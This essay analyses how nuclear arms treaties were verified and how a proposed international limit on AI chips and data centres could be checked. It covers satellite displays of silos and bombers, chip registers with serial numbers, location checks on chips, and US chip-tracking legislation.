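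Much of the compliance may be due to a lack of motive to cheat. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) interprets Russia's suspension as an attempt to use the treaty as leverage over Ukraine, not as a rejection of limits. If Russia did not want more deployed warheads, it would have stayed near 1,550 with or without inspectors. Compliance alone therefore cannot show whether the checks deterred cheating or Russia had no wish to cheat.

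The INF Treaty is a useful case because, according to the United States, Russia violated it by developing a banned ground-launched cruise missile. The United States left the treaty over the missile in 2019. INF inspections had ended in 2001, so American intelligence had to find the missile without them. It did, but too late to inform the Senate's 2010 vote on New START. According to Smith, senators did not know then that Russia was preparing the violation.

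Defenders of New START pointed out that monitors at the Votkinsk gate would not have found this missile either. Smith agrees, but replies that the monitors' job was to count missiles at a declared factory while the United States used satellites and other intelligence to look for secret activity elsewhere. This seems the right way to judge cooperative measures in general. The United States learned a great deal from them about the forces Russia had declared, so its analysts had less to explain when satellites detected something unexpected. But the measures could not reveal a weapon that Russia deliberately kept out of the system.

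### Scoring the treaties

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, held a two-day research event where one team tried to put verification on a numerical scale. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
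- whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- the provisions for national technical means

The team gave the first two features a weight of 2, the next two a weight of 1.5, and the last two lower weights. START scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed system of checks, scored 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think the superpower treaties scored well mainly because both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks.

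The ranking is plausible, but the weights are the team's judgement, and an online version lets users change them. The low weight for national technical means is odd, because the United States and Russia relied on them for most of their information. New START also scores less than two points below START, although it dropped the displays and factory monitoring and exchanged far less flight-test data. A sceptic like Smith would see a much wider gap, while a defender of New START might see none, because its simpler limits needed fewer checks and the score doesn't account for what a treaty limits.

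Most importantly, the score reflects only a treaty's terms, whether or not the parties carry them out. New START's 56.84 would have been the same in 2019, when inspectors were visiting Russian bases, and in 2024, when Russia was sending neither data nor notices. To measure confidence itself, a researcher would need to know how much the uncertainty in the American estimate of Russian warheads grew between those years, and that figure is not public.

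## Could displays to satellites replace inspectors?

In November 2025, three months before New START expired, Morić, a Princeton physicist, and Korda, a nuclear analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, proposed an interim agreement that would rely on satellites instead of inspectors. Under their method, which they call "cooperative technical means", each side would show its weapons to the other's satellites at agreed times and mark some of them so that analysts could tell them apart in satellite images.

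START used open garages and rolled-out bombers in a similar way, but it had inspectors to check what a photograph could not show. Under the proposal, satellite images would also have to show whether a silo holds a missile and how many warheads the missile carries.

### Declarations first, displays second

The first step, before the displays, would restore most of what the two sides stopped doing in 2023. They would recommit to New START's limits of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all, and 1,550 deployed warheads. They would again exchange data on the numbers, types and locations of their weapons, and notify each other when they produced or scrapped any. They would also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, and set up a commission to settle disputes.

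Morić and Korda would accept an informal political arrangement in place of a treaty. It would not need a Senate vote, and other nuclear powers such as China, Britain and France could join. Any member could leave easily, but a legal obligation might not add much, since Russia stopped sending data and notices in 2023 while a binding treaty was in force.

The first step is probably worth more than the second. Morić and Korda conclude from the State Department's 2024 assessment that remote monitoring can detect large violations for at least two years without cooperation. But that assessment drew on earlier Russian declarations, which were more than three years old by late 2026. New declarations would again give analysts figures that a single photograph could contradict.

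### What a satellite can make out

Whether an analyst can identify a feature such as the B-52's fins depends on the image's resolution, which is about 30 centimetres per pixel in good commercial images and 10 or less in American government ones. Some firms advertise images that software has sharpened to the equivalent of 15 centimetres, but software can only estimate detail that the camera did not record.

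Morić and Korda take their thresholds from an American rating scale for reconnaissance images and from a 1996 brief by the US arms control agency.

| Task | Resolution needed | Commercial image (30 cm) | US government image (10 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot the vehicles and equipment that load a silo | 2.5–4.5 m | Yes | Yes |
| See that a silo door is open | 1.2–2.5 m | Yes | Yes |
| Tell similar aircraft apart | 1 m | Yes | Yes |
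| Tell similar vehicles apart | 0.3 m | Just | Yes |
| Describe an aircraft's dimensions and parts | 0.15 m | No | Yes |
| Describe a vehicle's dimensions and parts | 0.06 m | No | No |
| Describe nuclear weapon components | 0.03 m | No | No |

Commercial satellites pass the first two tests easily, but an open door and a parked crane are only signs that something is happening at a silo. Neither source gives a threshold for seeing whether a missile is inside.

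Ordinary cameras also need daylight and clear skies. Synthetic aperture radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Each satellite combines the echoes it collects along its path to produce a much sharper image than its small antenna could from one spot. Metal objects such as launchers and cranes stand out, but radar images do not show colour, so they cannot be used to read painted markings.

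### Opening silos and submarine hatches

The requesting side would choose particular launchers and a time window. The owner would then open the silo doors, or the hatches of a submarine in port, while satellites passed over, and could cover any equipment inside that the agreement did not concern. The two sides would agree on a maximum number of requests per year.

These displays matter because New START counted a silo as deployed only if it held a missile, so a government could have declared a silo empty and secretly loaded it. START avoided this problem by counting every deployed silo as full. Negotiators could return to that rule and do without silo displays if both sides accepted that some empty silos would be counted as full.

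Existing commercial images suggest that a resolution of 30 centimetres is not sharp enough to show whether a missile tube is loaded. In one picture of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda can see five bumps in the missile tubes, which could be missile canisters or protective water seals. A tube two metres wide is only about seven pixels across at that resolution. At 10 centimetres it would be 20 pixels across, and Morić and Korda think such images could probably show whether a silo was loaded, given good weather and the owner's cooperation.

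The owner could still try to mislead the camera, for example with an inflatable dummy or a cover that made a loaded silo look empty. Morić and Korda suggest painting the missile's shroud in a distinctive colour, lighting the silo's interior, or putting radar reflectors in empty silos. These measures would help an honest owner to be believed, but a dishonest one might put the reflector on top of the cover. The displays would therefore be much more convincing if monitors had also been watching for missiles being brought in.

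### Watching crews load missiles

Loading a missile is slow and hard to hide. A Sandia National Laboratories report from 2000 estimated that a crew needed about 12 hours to load an SS-18 into its silo. The work involves guards, heavy equipment and support vehicles, which analysts can see in images 15 times coarser than the commercial standard.

New START did not require advance notice of loading, but Morić and Korda propose that each side give it. An unannounced loading would then be a violation in itself, and analysts could prove it without seeing inside the silo.

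Because satellites follow predictable orbits, a crew could wait for a gap between passes. The longest gap matters more than the number of passes. Four passes a day at six-hour intervals would catch a 12-hour loading at least once. But if all four came between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., a crew could start at 4 p.m. and finish by 4 a.m. without any satellite overhead. Radar satellites can fill the night-time gap. Morić and Korda cite simulations in which commercial satellites, whether optical or radar, passed often enough to detect loading.

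The 12-hour figure may be too high for lighter missiles, because the SS-18 was the heaviest Soviet ICBM. Morić and Korda presume that other missiles take about as long, but if a lighter one took four hours, monitors would need satellite passes less than four hours apart.

Crews also work on silos for innocent reasons. Morić and Korda print pictures of cranes and loading vehicles at two Russian missile fields and one Chinese one, which they describe as showing "maintenance or loading operations". They would look for an abnormal rate of work. If a base normally serviced five silos a year and then serviced 40, the other side would have good reason to ask why. This method would probably miss a single silo loaded under cover of a repair.

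### Codes that satellites can read

Satellites could not read START's serial numbers, so Morić and Korda suggest painting a code on each bomber's fuselage or wings, large enough for a satellite to read. A database shared only by the parties would link the code to the aircraft's type, base and operating history. Software would find and count the bombers in radar satellite images, which can be taken in any weather, and optical satellites would read the codes when the sky was clear.

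The codes would have to be large. The smallest readable character is about five pixels wide and seven high, so a six-character code with one-pixel gaps would be 35 pixels long. That is 10.5 metres by 2.1 metres at 30-centimetre resolution, and 3.5 metres by 0.7 metres at 10-centimetre resolution. A B-52's wing has room for either, but the larger code might not fit on a missile truck. Morić and Korda therefore allow a simpler marking for launchers, which identifies the base but not the vehicle. Crews could remove or cover it before a patrol.

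Mobile launchers were a weak point in verification even when inspectors could visit. After the United States announced an inspection under New START, Russia had an hour before it had to lock down the base, and American inspectors found that an hour was often long enough to move launchers out.

Giving each launcher its own code would help because analysts could combine pictures from different days. Suppose a base declares 27 launchers but has 28, and each launcher is in view at two displays out of three. Without codes, analysts would have to see all 28 at once to detect the extra one, which would happen about once in 85,000 displays. With codes, they would have an 89 per cent chance of reading all 28 within five displays.

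A cheating government could copy a declared launcher's painted code more easily than a serial number stamped at a factory. The simpler base markings would not let analysts combine pictures.

### Counting warheads from orbit

Under New START, inspectors picked a missile, and the host showed them the missile's front section with a cover over the reentry vehicles. The inspectors counted the bumps in the cover. In the remote version, the crew would take the front section off the missile and uncover the reentry vehicles while a satellite passed over.

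Morić and Korda think the warhead covers would be unnecessary, because a camera several hundred kilometres away could not record a warhead's exact dimensions or materials. Dropping them would end an old dispute over the hard covers that American crews put on the warheads of the Trident II submarine missile. Russian inspectors disliked these covers because they suspected that the missile could carry more than the eight warheads allowed for it.

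Telling displayed reentry vehicles apart would require very sharp satellite images. If a reentry vehicle is half a metre wide at its base, it is less than two pixels across in a commercial image and five pixels across in one with 10-centimetre pixels. Two vehicles standing 20 centimetres apart would probably blur together in the commercial image.

Timing is a harder problem. Morić and Korda say that the host would learn which missile had been chosen too late to change the number of reentry vehicles. But the crew would need enough time to open the silo and lift off the front section, and a crew that can do that can probably also remove a reentry vehicle. This is why New START let inspectors keep the lifting equipment and transport vehicles in sight. Satellites would have to watch the silo almost continuously to replace the inspectors.

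A satellite cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy of the same shape. New START's inspectors could use radiation detectors to check an object that the host had declared non-nuclear. Remote counting gives only a maximum number of warheads, but this is still useful because the count is meant to show that a side is not over its limit. Counting a decoy as a warhead hurts only the side that owns the decoy.

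A host with no inspectors to look after might accept more checks each year. In the earlier example, where ten of 400 missiles carry an extra warhead, making 30 random checks instead of ten would raise the chance of finding at least one of them from 22 to 53 per cent. But crews would have to take the front off 30 working missiles a year, so it is hard to accept Morić and Korda's assurance that none of their displays would significantly interfere with routine operations.

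They also suggest an alternative, a rule that counts a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, as New START did for bombers. That number is hard to choose. If the agreement kept New START's limit of 1,550 warheads, counting the most each missile could carry would put Russia well over the limit on the first day. Counting the number that missiles normally carry would let either side add warheads without breaking the agreement.

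### Roads, chains and storage bunkers

Satellites cannot see inside bunkers. New START did not limit stored warheads, and inspectors had no right to enter the stores. It also did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 and the United States about 200. Morić and Korda would lock down the declared stores and watch whether anything left, without trying to count any of these weapons.

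Radar is well suited to this because it records how far each echo has travelled and how strong it is. If the waves are three centimetres long, a surface that sinks by one millimetre lengthens the round trip by two millimetres, or a fifteenth of a wavelength, which is measurable. Analysts compare images from two passes and look for places where the echoes no longer match. A truck that drove across a field between the passes leaves a visible line even if no satellite imaged the truck. The Finnish radar company ICEYE detected tracks this way near a military base at Yelnya in Russia before the invasion of Ukraine.

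The host could make this easier. It could cover access roads with compacted sand, which shows tracks well, or lay metal chains across them. A truck would move the chains but wind would not, and the next radar image would show that they had shifted. Concrete blocks in front of the bunker gates would force the host to bring in heavy equipment before it could remove anything. These measures would cost almost nothing and reveal little.

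Displays to satellites would not detect a handful of warheads, as Morić and Korda accept. They would also require inspectors at the start to confirm that sites declared free of warheads really were. This part of the plan therefore depends on Russia eventually agreeing to visits of some kind.

### Who else would be watching

If Russia uncovered a missile's warheads for American satellites to photograph, Chinese or commercial satellites overhead might photograph them too. Morić and Korda reply that the two sides could secretly agree on a time and place and keep the display short. They add that nuclear powers have already published clearer pictures of their own reentry vehicles than a satellite could take.

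The reply is reasonable for warheads, but it is hard to reconcile with another advantage they claim. They want the parties to use commercial images so that a government could publish proof of a violation without revealing what its own satellites can do. A display is hard to keep secret if a company can photograph it and sell the images. For silos, bombers and launchers, the parties would probably have to accept that others would see the displays.

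China might find this harder to accept than Russia or the United States. In 2021 outside analysts found hundreds of new silos in northern China within about two months. Beijing may not want other governments to know which silos hold missiles, for much the same reason that American planners once wanted to shuffle the MX among its shelters. Opening the silo doors would reveal this.

Morić and Korda write that their measures could provide the same degree of transparency as New START's checks, but also that the measures would at first be less likely to detect violations than a system with inspectors. These claims do not quite agree, and the second is easier to believe. Satellites could replace most of what inspectors did for silos, submarines and bombers, but only part of it for mobile launchers. For warheads, the time between the request and the picture would leave real doubt.

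The proposal does not seem to have drawn a detailed published critique in its first year. The Federation of American Scientists and the British American Security Information Council (BASIC) have begun a related two-year project, announced in *FAS Receives $500k Grant On Emerging Disruptive Technologies*. It will study how new technologies affect mobile missiles and submarines, and what that means for nuclear stability. The project is directly relevant to the displays because, as Vaynman warns, better monitoring can also help an attacker.

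In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Patton and Podvig (2025) go further in one respect. They propose "demonstrative verification", in which a state shows on its own initiative that it is keeping a commitment, without a treaty or negotiated inspections. Russia, for example, could open some silo doors without any other state's agreement. But a government that chooses which silos to open, and when, proves much less than one that must open whichever silo its rival names.

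### Is either government interested?

Neither government appears to have taken up the proposal in public. Morić and Korda designed it around Russia's objection to inspectors. When President Putin suspended New START in 2023, he complained that the Americans "keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities" while seeking Russia's defeat. Displays would at least partly meet that complaint, but they would not help if Moscow's real aim was to pressure Washington over Ukraine.

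Russia offered at least part of the first step for a while. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump turned down Putin's proposal to keep observing New START's main limits, and that his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called instead for a new kind of arms control that included China. In October 2026 the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Russia and the United States had no arms control dialogue apart from occasional meetings on the sidelines of other events, according to RIA Novosti's *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков* (2026).

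Washington then surprised many observers by pushing for talks on nuclear cuts at the November summit in Shenzhen (Höller, *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi*, 2026). When asked beforehand whether he would insist on inspections, Trump gave no definite answer (Kommersant, *Трамп допустил проведение ядерных инспекций в России, Китае и США*, 2026). This leaves room for an agreement without inspectors, but it is not evidence that anyone in his administration has considered one.

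By December the United States was still not negotiating with either Russia or China. The Arms Control Association wants those three countries, Britain and France to freeze the size of their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and to promise not to add warheads to their existing missiles. Satellites could check most of the freeze with little help, but checking the promise about warheads would require either displays of the kind Morić and Korda describe or inspectors.

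## How could a declared inventory of AI chips be checked?

A government that wanted to limit AI by limiting chips would depend on declared figures even more than the nuclear powers did. Satellites can find a closed silo, even though they can't see the warhead inside. An AI chip is small enough to carry in a suitcase, and a photograph of a data centre shows the building and its cooling equipment but not the chips.

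No international agreement yet requires any country to declare its chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published plan for doing so. It is a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building AI that would outperform people at every mental task. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that such a system would most likely kill everyone if companies built it by present methods. They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. Their rules for counting chips are still worth examining, because any agreement that limited chips would face the same practical problems.

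### Why chips

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations that adjust it until it performs well. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips working together. The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025.

Chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other things a developer needs, because chips are physical objects. Few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the advanced processors they contain. Two or three companies dominate the special memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. One state cannot reliably find out what another state's computers are doing,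 according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

A count of chips would not show how they are used. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

### What each government would declare

Under the draft, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, put it in a declared facility and enter it in a register. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. Each government would update it at least every 90 days, whereas New START required updates only twice a year.

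The United States and the Soviet Union owned all their own missiles, but private companies own most AI chips. A government would have to collect figures from cloud companies, universities and start-ups, and could pass on a wrong number without knowing it. This weakens one of the main benefits of a declaration, which is that a mismatch can expose cheating. If an inspector found 9,900 chips where the register listed 10,000, the gap would not prove cheating, because a warehouse mistake could plausibly explain it.

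Production records offer the best independent test. If factories had made 5 million chips of one type and certificates showed that 200,000 had been destroyed, the registers of all countries should add up to 4.8 million, minus the chips in groups too small to declare. A total of 4.5 million would leave 300,000 chips to explain.

Monitors could check a factory's reported output against its supplies. For example, if each chip needs six memory stacks, a factory that reported making 5 million chips would have used 30 million stacks. If memory companies had shipped it 31.5 million, the factory would have to show the other 1.5 million in stock or prove that it had scrapped them, because they would be enough for 250,000 more chips. The draft would make this comparison possible by requiring monitoring at every stage from memory and processors to final assembly. Any factory that monitors could not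 cover would have to stop making AI chips.

For chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server companies such as Dell and Supermicro. Foreign inspectors could look at samples of these records instead of complete customer lists.

Sales records are a poor guide to chips that smugglers have diverted. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and it can be diverted at each sale. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher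 she interviewed, stresses how uncertain such figures are, because investigators know only about the schemes they have caught.

A smuggled chip might appear in an American company's records as a sale to Malaysia, and it would not appear in any register unless its owner in China admitted having it. An agreement would probably need an amnesty to persuade owners to declare such chips. The draft suggests something close to this, in which governments would pay owners to hand over their chips or house them in monitored facilities.

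Outsiders can trace some of the chip trade without anyone admitting to it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to map three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities. Such research could help test a Chinese declaration, though it is better at showing that a route exists than at counting the chips that used it.

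### Serial numbers and seals

Inspectors could check a register by sampling if it listed each chip's serial number. If 100 of the 10,000 chips listed at a site were missing, a random sample of 300 serial numbers would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only ten were missing, the chance would be about 26 per cent. An unlisted chip at the site would itself be evidence of a violation, as an untagged missile would have been in Fetter and Garwin's scheme.

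A printed number is easy to copy, but modern AI chips can also prove their identity electronically with a secret key stored inside them, which a forger would have to extract. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of its own research warns that today's chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this, and a government would be one. As with a copied missile number, the fraud would be obvious if the real chip and the impostor both responded to identity checks from different cities, so the forger would have to keep one of them from responding.

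Tamper-evident seals could reduce the number of items to inspect. Nvidia sells a rack of 72 linked chips, so a million chips would fill about 13,900 of them. Inspectors could seal each rack with something like the particle tag that Sandia designed for missiles, then check the seals on later visits instead of the chips. But technicians have to open racks to replace failed parts, so someone would have to watch the repairs and reseal the racks.

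### Location checks

American officials and researchers have given most attention to checking a chip's location remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) explains the usual method. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip answers with its authenticated identity, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within four milliseconds can be no more than 600 kilometres away. That rules out mainland China. A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays.

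The method is cheap. Transformer reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, that it would need 100 to 500 servers costing about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Updating the chips' software might cost less than $1 million.

CSET's researchers compared these timed exchanges, called ping checks, with physical inspections, inspections by post and by video, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip. They judged only physical inspections and ping checks to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Inventory software, the method closest to a company's own register, fell short on security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks did.

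Ping checks suit export controls better than they would suit a treaty inventory. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but an owner could move 1,000 chips from a declared data centre to a secret one across town and still pass.

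Chips in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond to ping checks. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 IAPS report, Avellar therefore suggests using ping checks first, then sending inspectors or requesting video when something looks wrong. She warns that a cheat could stage a video or generate it with AI.

Owners could also refuse the software update that makes the checks possible, as Scher and colleagues point out. Without a list of the chips that should respond, monitors couldn't tell which ones were missing. An earlier paper, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposed combining the checks with a central chip registry. With a registry, monitors could ask the owner of any unresponsive chip to explain why it isn't responding.

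*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, objects that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American cloud company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a strong objection to relying on location to enforce export rules, but it matters less for an inventory, whose first purpose is to establish how many chips exist and who has them.

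### What American law may soon require

The United States is closer to requiring such checks than any treaty is. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House of Representatives. A July 2025 draft, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have let the government choose among several methods:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
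- certificates from an American company that all the chips are accounted for, provided it keeps secure and continuous control of them
- ping checks
- other methods that the responsible cabinet secretary approves

The first two are close to declared inventories, though a company that certifies its own chips has an obvious interest in the answer.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a method, up from 180 days in the original bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill requires "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, so an owner might hide the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism is sound. An owner who knew the date could also borrow chips to fill empty racks, unless the auditors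 checked serial numbers.

The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. By the end of November, however, Nvidia was planning to require location checks from specialist cloud companies outside the United States, using a tracking tool that covers 100,000 chips, though it gave no starting date. It is hard to see how the rules could be infeasible if the largest supplier is preparing to impose something similar.

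In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the act would go into the Senate's annual defence bill with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and the text was expected within days. Congress had not yet voted on the final defence bill.

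Current export rules let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China case by case. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) argues that the H200 sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term without slowing China's effort to develop its own chips. If that is right, a growing share of China's chips will come from Chinese factories, where American tracking rules do not apply.

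The Chip Security Act would produce only part of an inventory, because it covers chips that leave the United States. It would not inform China about chips in Virginia or Washington about chips made by Huawei. Enforcement is also difficult. Avellar describes the Commerce Department's export bureau as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, but she thinks export checks could serve as a trial of methods for later international agreements. A trial would at least show how often honest companies lose track of their chips.

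### Sales, repairs and scrap

A register goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a chip. The draft would require 14 days' notice of every planned transfer, at home or abroad. START, by contrast, accepted notice after the move for missiles that were not on launchers. A joint technical body would have to approve each chip transfer, and inspectors could watch it. The draft presumes that sales within and between member countries will be approved and that sales to anyone else will be refused.

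Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an old method in which chip companies send employees to watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. It calls this method expensive and open to abuse.

Broken chips would create the most paperwork. If 2 per cent of a million chips failed each year, operators would have to account for 20,000 failures, or about 55 a day. That yearly total is nearly equal to the number of notices exchanged in New START's first ten years. A data centre could report its failures in batches, which would keep the notices manageable. Inspectors would find it harder to confirm that the chips were broken.

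An operator could write off 500 working chips as broken and then sell them. To prevent this, the draft by Scher and colleagues would count a broken or surplus chip as working until the technical body had certified its destruction, much as START kept counting a missile until its owner had scrapped it. Owners could not salvage or resell parts without permission. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to give owners a reason to hand them in.

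### One per cent of a million chips

Even a well-run register would contain mistakes. A country that declared a million H100s and miscounted by 1 per cent would be wrong by 10,000 chips. The draft would control any cluster larger than 16 chips, and 10,000 chips are enough for 625 clusters of 16.

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations, and how soon the drafters expect authorities to have found them all. The computing times assume that the chips run at half their top speed.

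| H100 chips | Share of a million | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 0.0016% | 2 years | Year 2 |

A secret group that held all 10,000 missing chips could complete a banned training run in just over a day. Ruling out even one hidden cluster of 16 chips would require a count accurate to 16 in a million, which no inventory of commercial goods is likely to achieve.

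But the missing chips would mostly be scattered among hundreds of owners, and ordinary training needs chips in one place. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre of that size, are unsure about one with 1,000 chips, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. If so, accounting matters most for clusters of about 1,000 chips or fewer, and a counting error of 0.1 per cent would be a more useful target than 1 per cent.

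The inefficiency of training across scattered chips might not protect an agreement for long. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. In that case, 667 groups of 15 chips, each too small to declare, could add up to a serious project. The draft forbids owners from linking small groups into a larger cluster, but monitors would have to detect the links to enforce this.

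Honest recording errors would also make cheating harder to detect. If each chip in an inventory of one million had an independent 1 per cent chance of being recorded wrongly, the number of discrepancies would usually fall between about 9,800 and 10,200, and another 1,000 missing chips would stand out. But nobody would know the normal error rate that precisely. If it could be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 per cent, a cheat could remove up to 2,000 chips without taking the total outside the expected range.

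Serial numbers would help because monitors would know which chips were missing, not just how many. They could ask each owner about specific chips, and would soon learn whether the missing ones were spread evenly or concentrated in a few companies.

The uncertainty about past sales is much larger than any likely bookkeeping error. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. That range spans 900,000 chips, 90 times the error in the example. Finding old chips would therefore help an agreement more than perfecting the records of new ones.

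### Where the comparison with missiles fails

The most useful parallel is Votkinsk, where Americans counted new missiles at the factory gate. Because chip production is concentrated, monitors could count new AI chips in much the same way. They would also have to tell AI chips from phone processors made in the same plants. Scher and colleagues think this would be easy at present because AI chips have unusually large memories and specialised circuits, though they admit that a chip's outward appearance is a poor guide to what it can do.

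Votkinsk, however, was in Russia, a party to the treaty. The most important chip factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory and which could hardly sign a treaty as China's equal. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could follow the rules without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China would also have to admit monitors to its own factories, whose output it is trying to expand.

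Under START, American officials worried about stocks hidden before the count, and hidden chips would be a worse problem. Old chips lose value quickly because they typically work for only a few years, but the number of operations needed to train a model to a given standard has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a hidden cluster could, after two years, produce the same result with a ninth of the computing. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into better training methods, but that restriction would be much harder to verify than a count of chips.

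START kept mobile missiles safe by limiting what each display revealed. The draft treaty would instead gather chips at declared sites, partly so that other governments could watch them more easily and, in a crisis, attack them. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because the threat of attack would discourage a country from breaking the agreement. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that the threat would also discourage countries from joining, and would give those that did join a reason to keep some chips off the register.

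## What could AI data centres disclose or display?

Monitors who cannot find an individual AI chip may still be able to find the building it is in. The chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a company running tens of thousands of them in one place needs a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors.

Epoch AI, a research group, surveys the world's largest AI data centres using satellite images of this equipment, along with permits and company statements. By December 2026 the survey covered 96 sites with room for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Including cooling and other overheads, the sites could draw 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that they hold about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 30 and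 79.

### What shows from above

Analysts look for three features that warehouses and factories rarely have together. Cooling units, which are rectangular boxes with fans on top, sit on the roof or beside the building. Backup generators stand in rows along the walls, and a substation connects the site to the grid. In China the substation is often indoors, but its cables still come out of the building.

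Construction is visible long before a site opens. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, show cleared land and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images at about 30 centimetres per pixel.

Analysts can also tell roughly when a building starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a site in Inner Mongolia, China. In June 2025, some fans on the first building's cooling towers left coloured smears in a satellite image, a sign that they were turning. Nine months later, vapour above the towers suggested that the building was still running. Another building had cooling towers by then but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch AI did not count it as operational until May 2026, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

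Company announcements can be less reliable than satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the two for a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. However, an image from 3 April shows that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase.

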